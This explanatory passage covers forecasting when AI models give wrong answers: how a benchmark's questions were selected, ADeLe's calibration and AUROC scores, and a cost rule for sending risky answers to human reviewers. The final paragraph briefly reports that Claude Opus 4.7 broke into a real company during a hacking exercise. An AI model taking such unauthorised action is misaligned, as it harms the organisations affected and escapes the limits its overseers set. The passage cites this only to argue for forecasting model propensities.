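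The 73 per cent figure depends heavily on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They started from widely shared social media posts about silly errors, sorted a trial set of 500 questions into 23 narrow abilities, and wrote new questions for each ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. The result therefore shows where errors cluster among questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Errors may cluster differently in everyday use.

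A designer also can't predict most individual failures from the category alone. The five best models, given four tries, answered at least one question correctly in every group of variants, so no group was entirely beyond them and their failures were intermittent. Errors are more likely when a question involves a photograph, but a designer still can't tell which photograph will cause one, or whether the same photograph will cause one again.

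Google DeepMind launched the test with a three-week public contest that offered $50,000 in prizes to people who could find more tasks that the leading models get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Finding new failures evidently still takes a lot of searching, even with a detailed set of categories to start from.

### Sending risky cases to a person

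An imperfect forecast can still be useful if the designer does something sensible with it. The most obvious use is to have a person check the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company £50 on average and a check costs £5. A check is worthwhile when

probability of failure × £50 > £5

so the company should check every answer with more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, assuming the person catches the error.

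This rule needs roughly correct probabilities as well as a good ranking. ADeLe's forecast probabilities were close to the actual success rates, differing by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar questions and 4 points for new tests. An error of 4 points matters when the threshold is 10 per cent, so the company would want to compare forecasts with results on its own cases before relying on the rule.

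The next table shows roughly what ADeLe's AUROC scores would mean for 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. It assumes forecast scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, and the company sets its threshold halfway between the two peaks.

| AUROC | Wrong answers caught | Right answers checked needlessly | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (new tests) | 68 | 285 | 32 |
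| 0.84 (familiar questions) | 76 | 217 | 24 |

A reviewer who uses a forecast with an AUROC of 0.75 to choose 353 answers to check catches 68 errors, compared with about 35 if the answers are chosen at random. Roughly doubling the errors caught in the same time could easily justify the forecast's cost in an insurance office. But almost a third of the errors still get through, which is too many for a system in which a single missed error could kill someone.

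A designer could also send the risky cases to a stronger model, or have the system decline to answer. *RPRA* (2026) studies forecasts that a system makes before it writes an answer, so it can avoid generating a bad one. For long answers, which may be partly right, *PIE* (2025) forecasts a quality score and a range around it. That method needed as few as 16 graded examples to reach its usual accuracy, so even a small team could try it.

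All of these forecasts predict the quality of answers. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during a hacking exercise, the failure was not a wrong answer, so a forecast of its accuracy would not have predicted it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies ADeLe's ratings to research on propensities, which are what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A forecast of propensities would be closer to what agent designers need.
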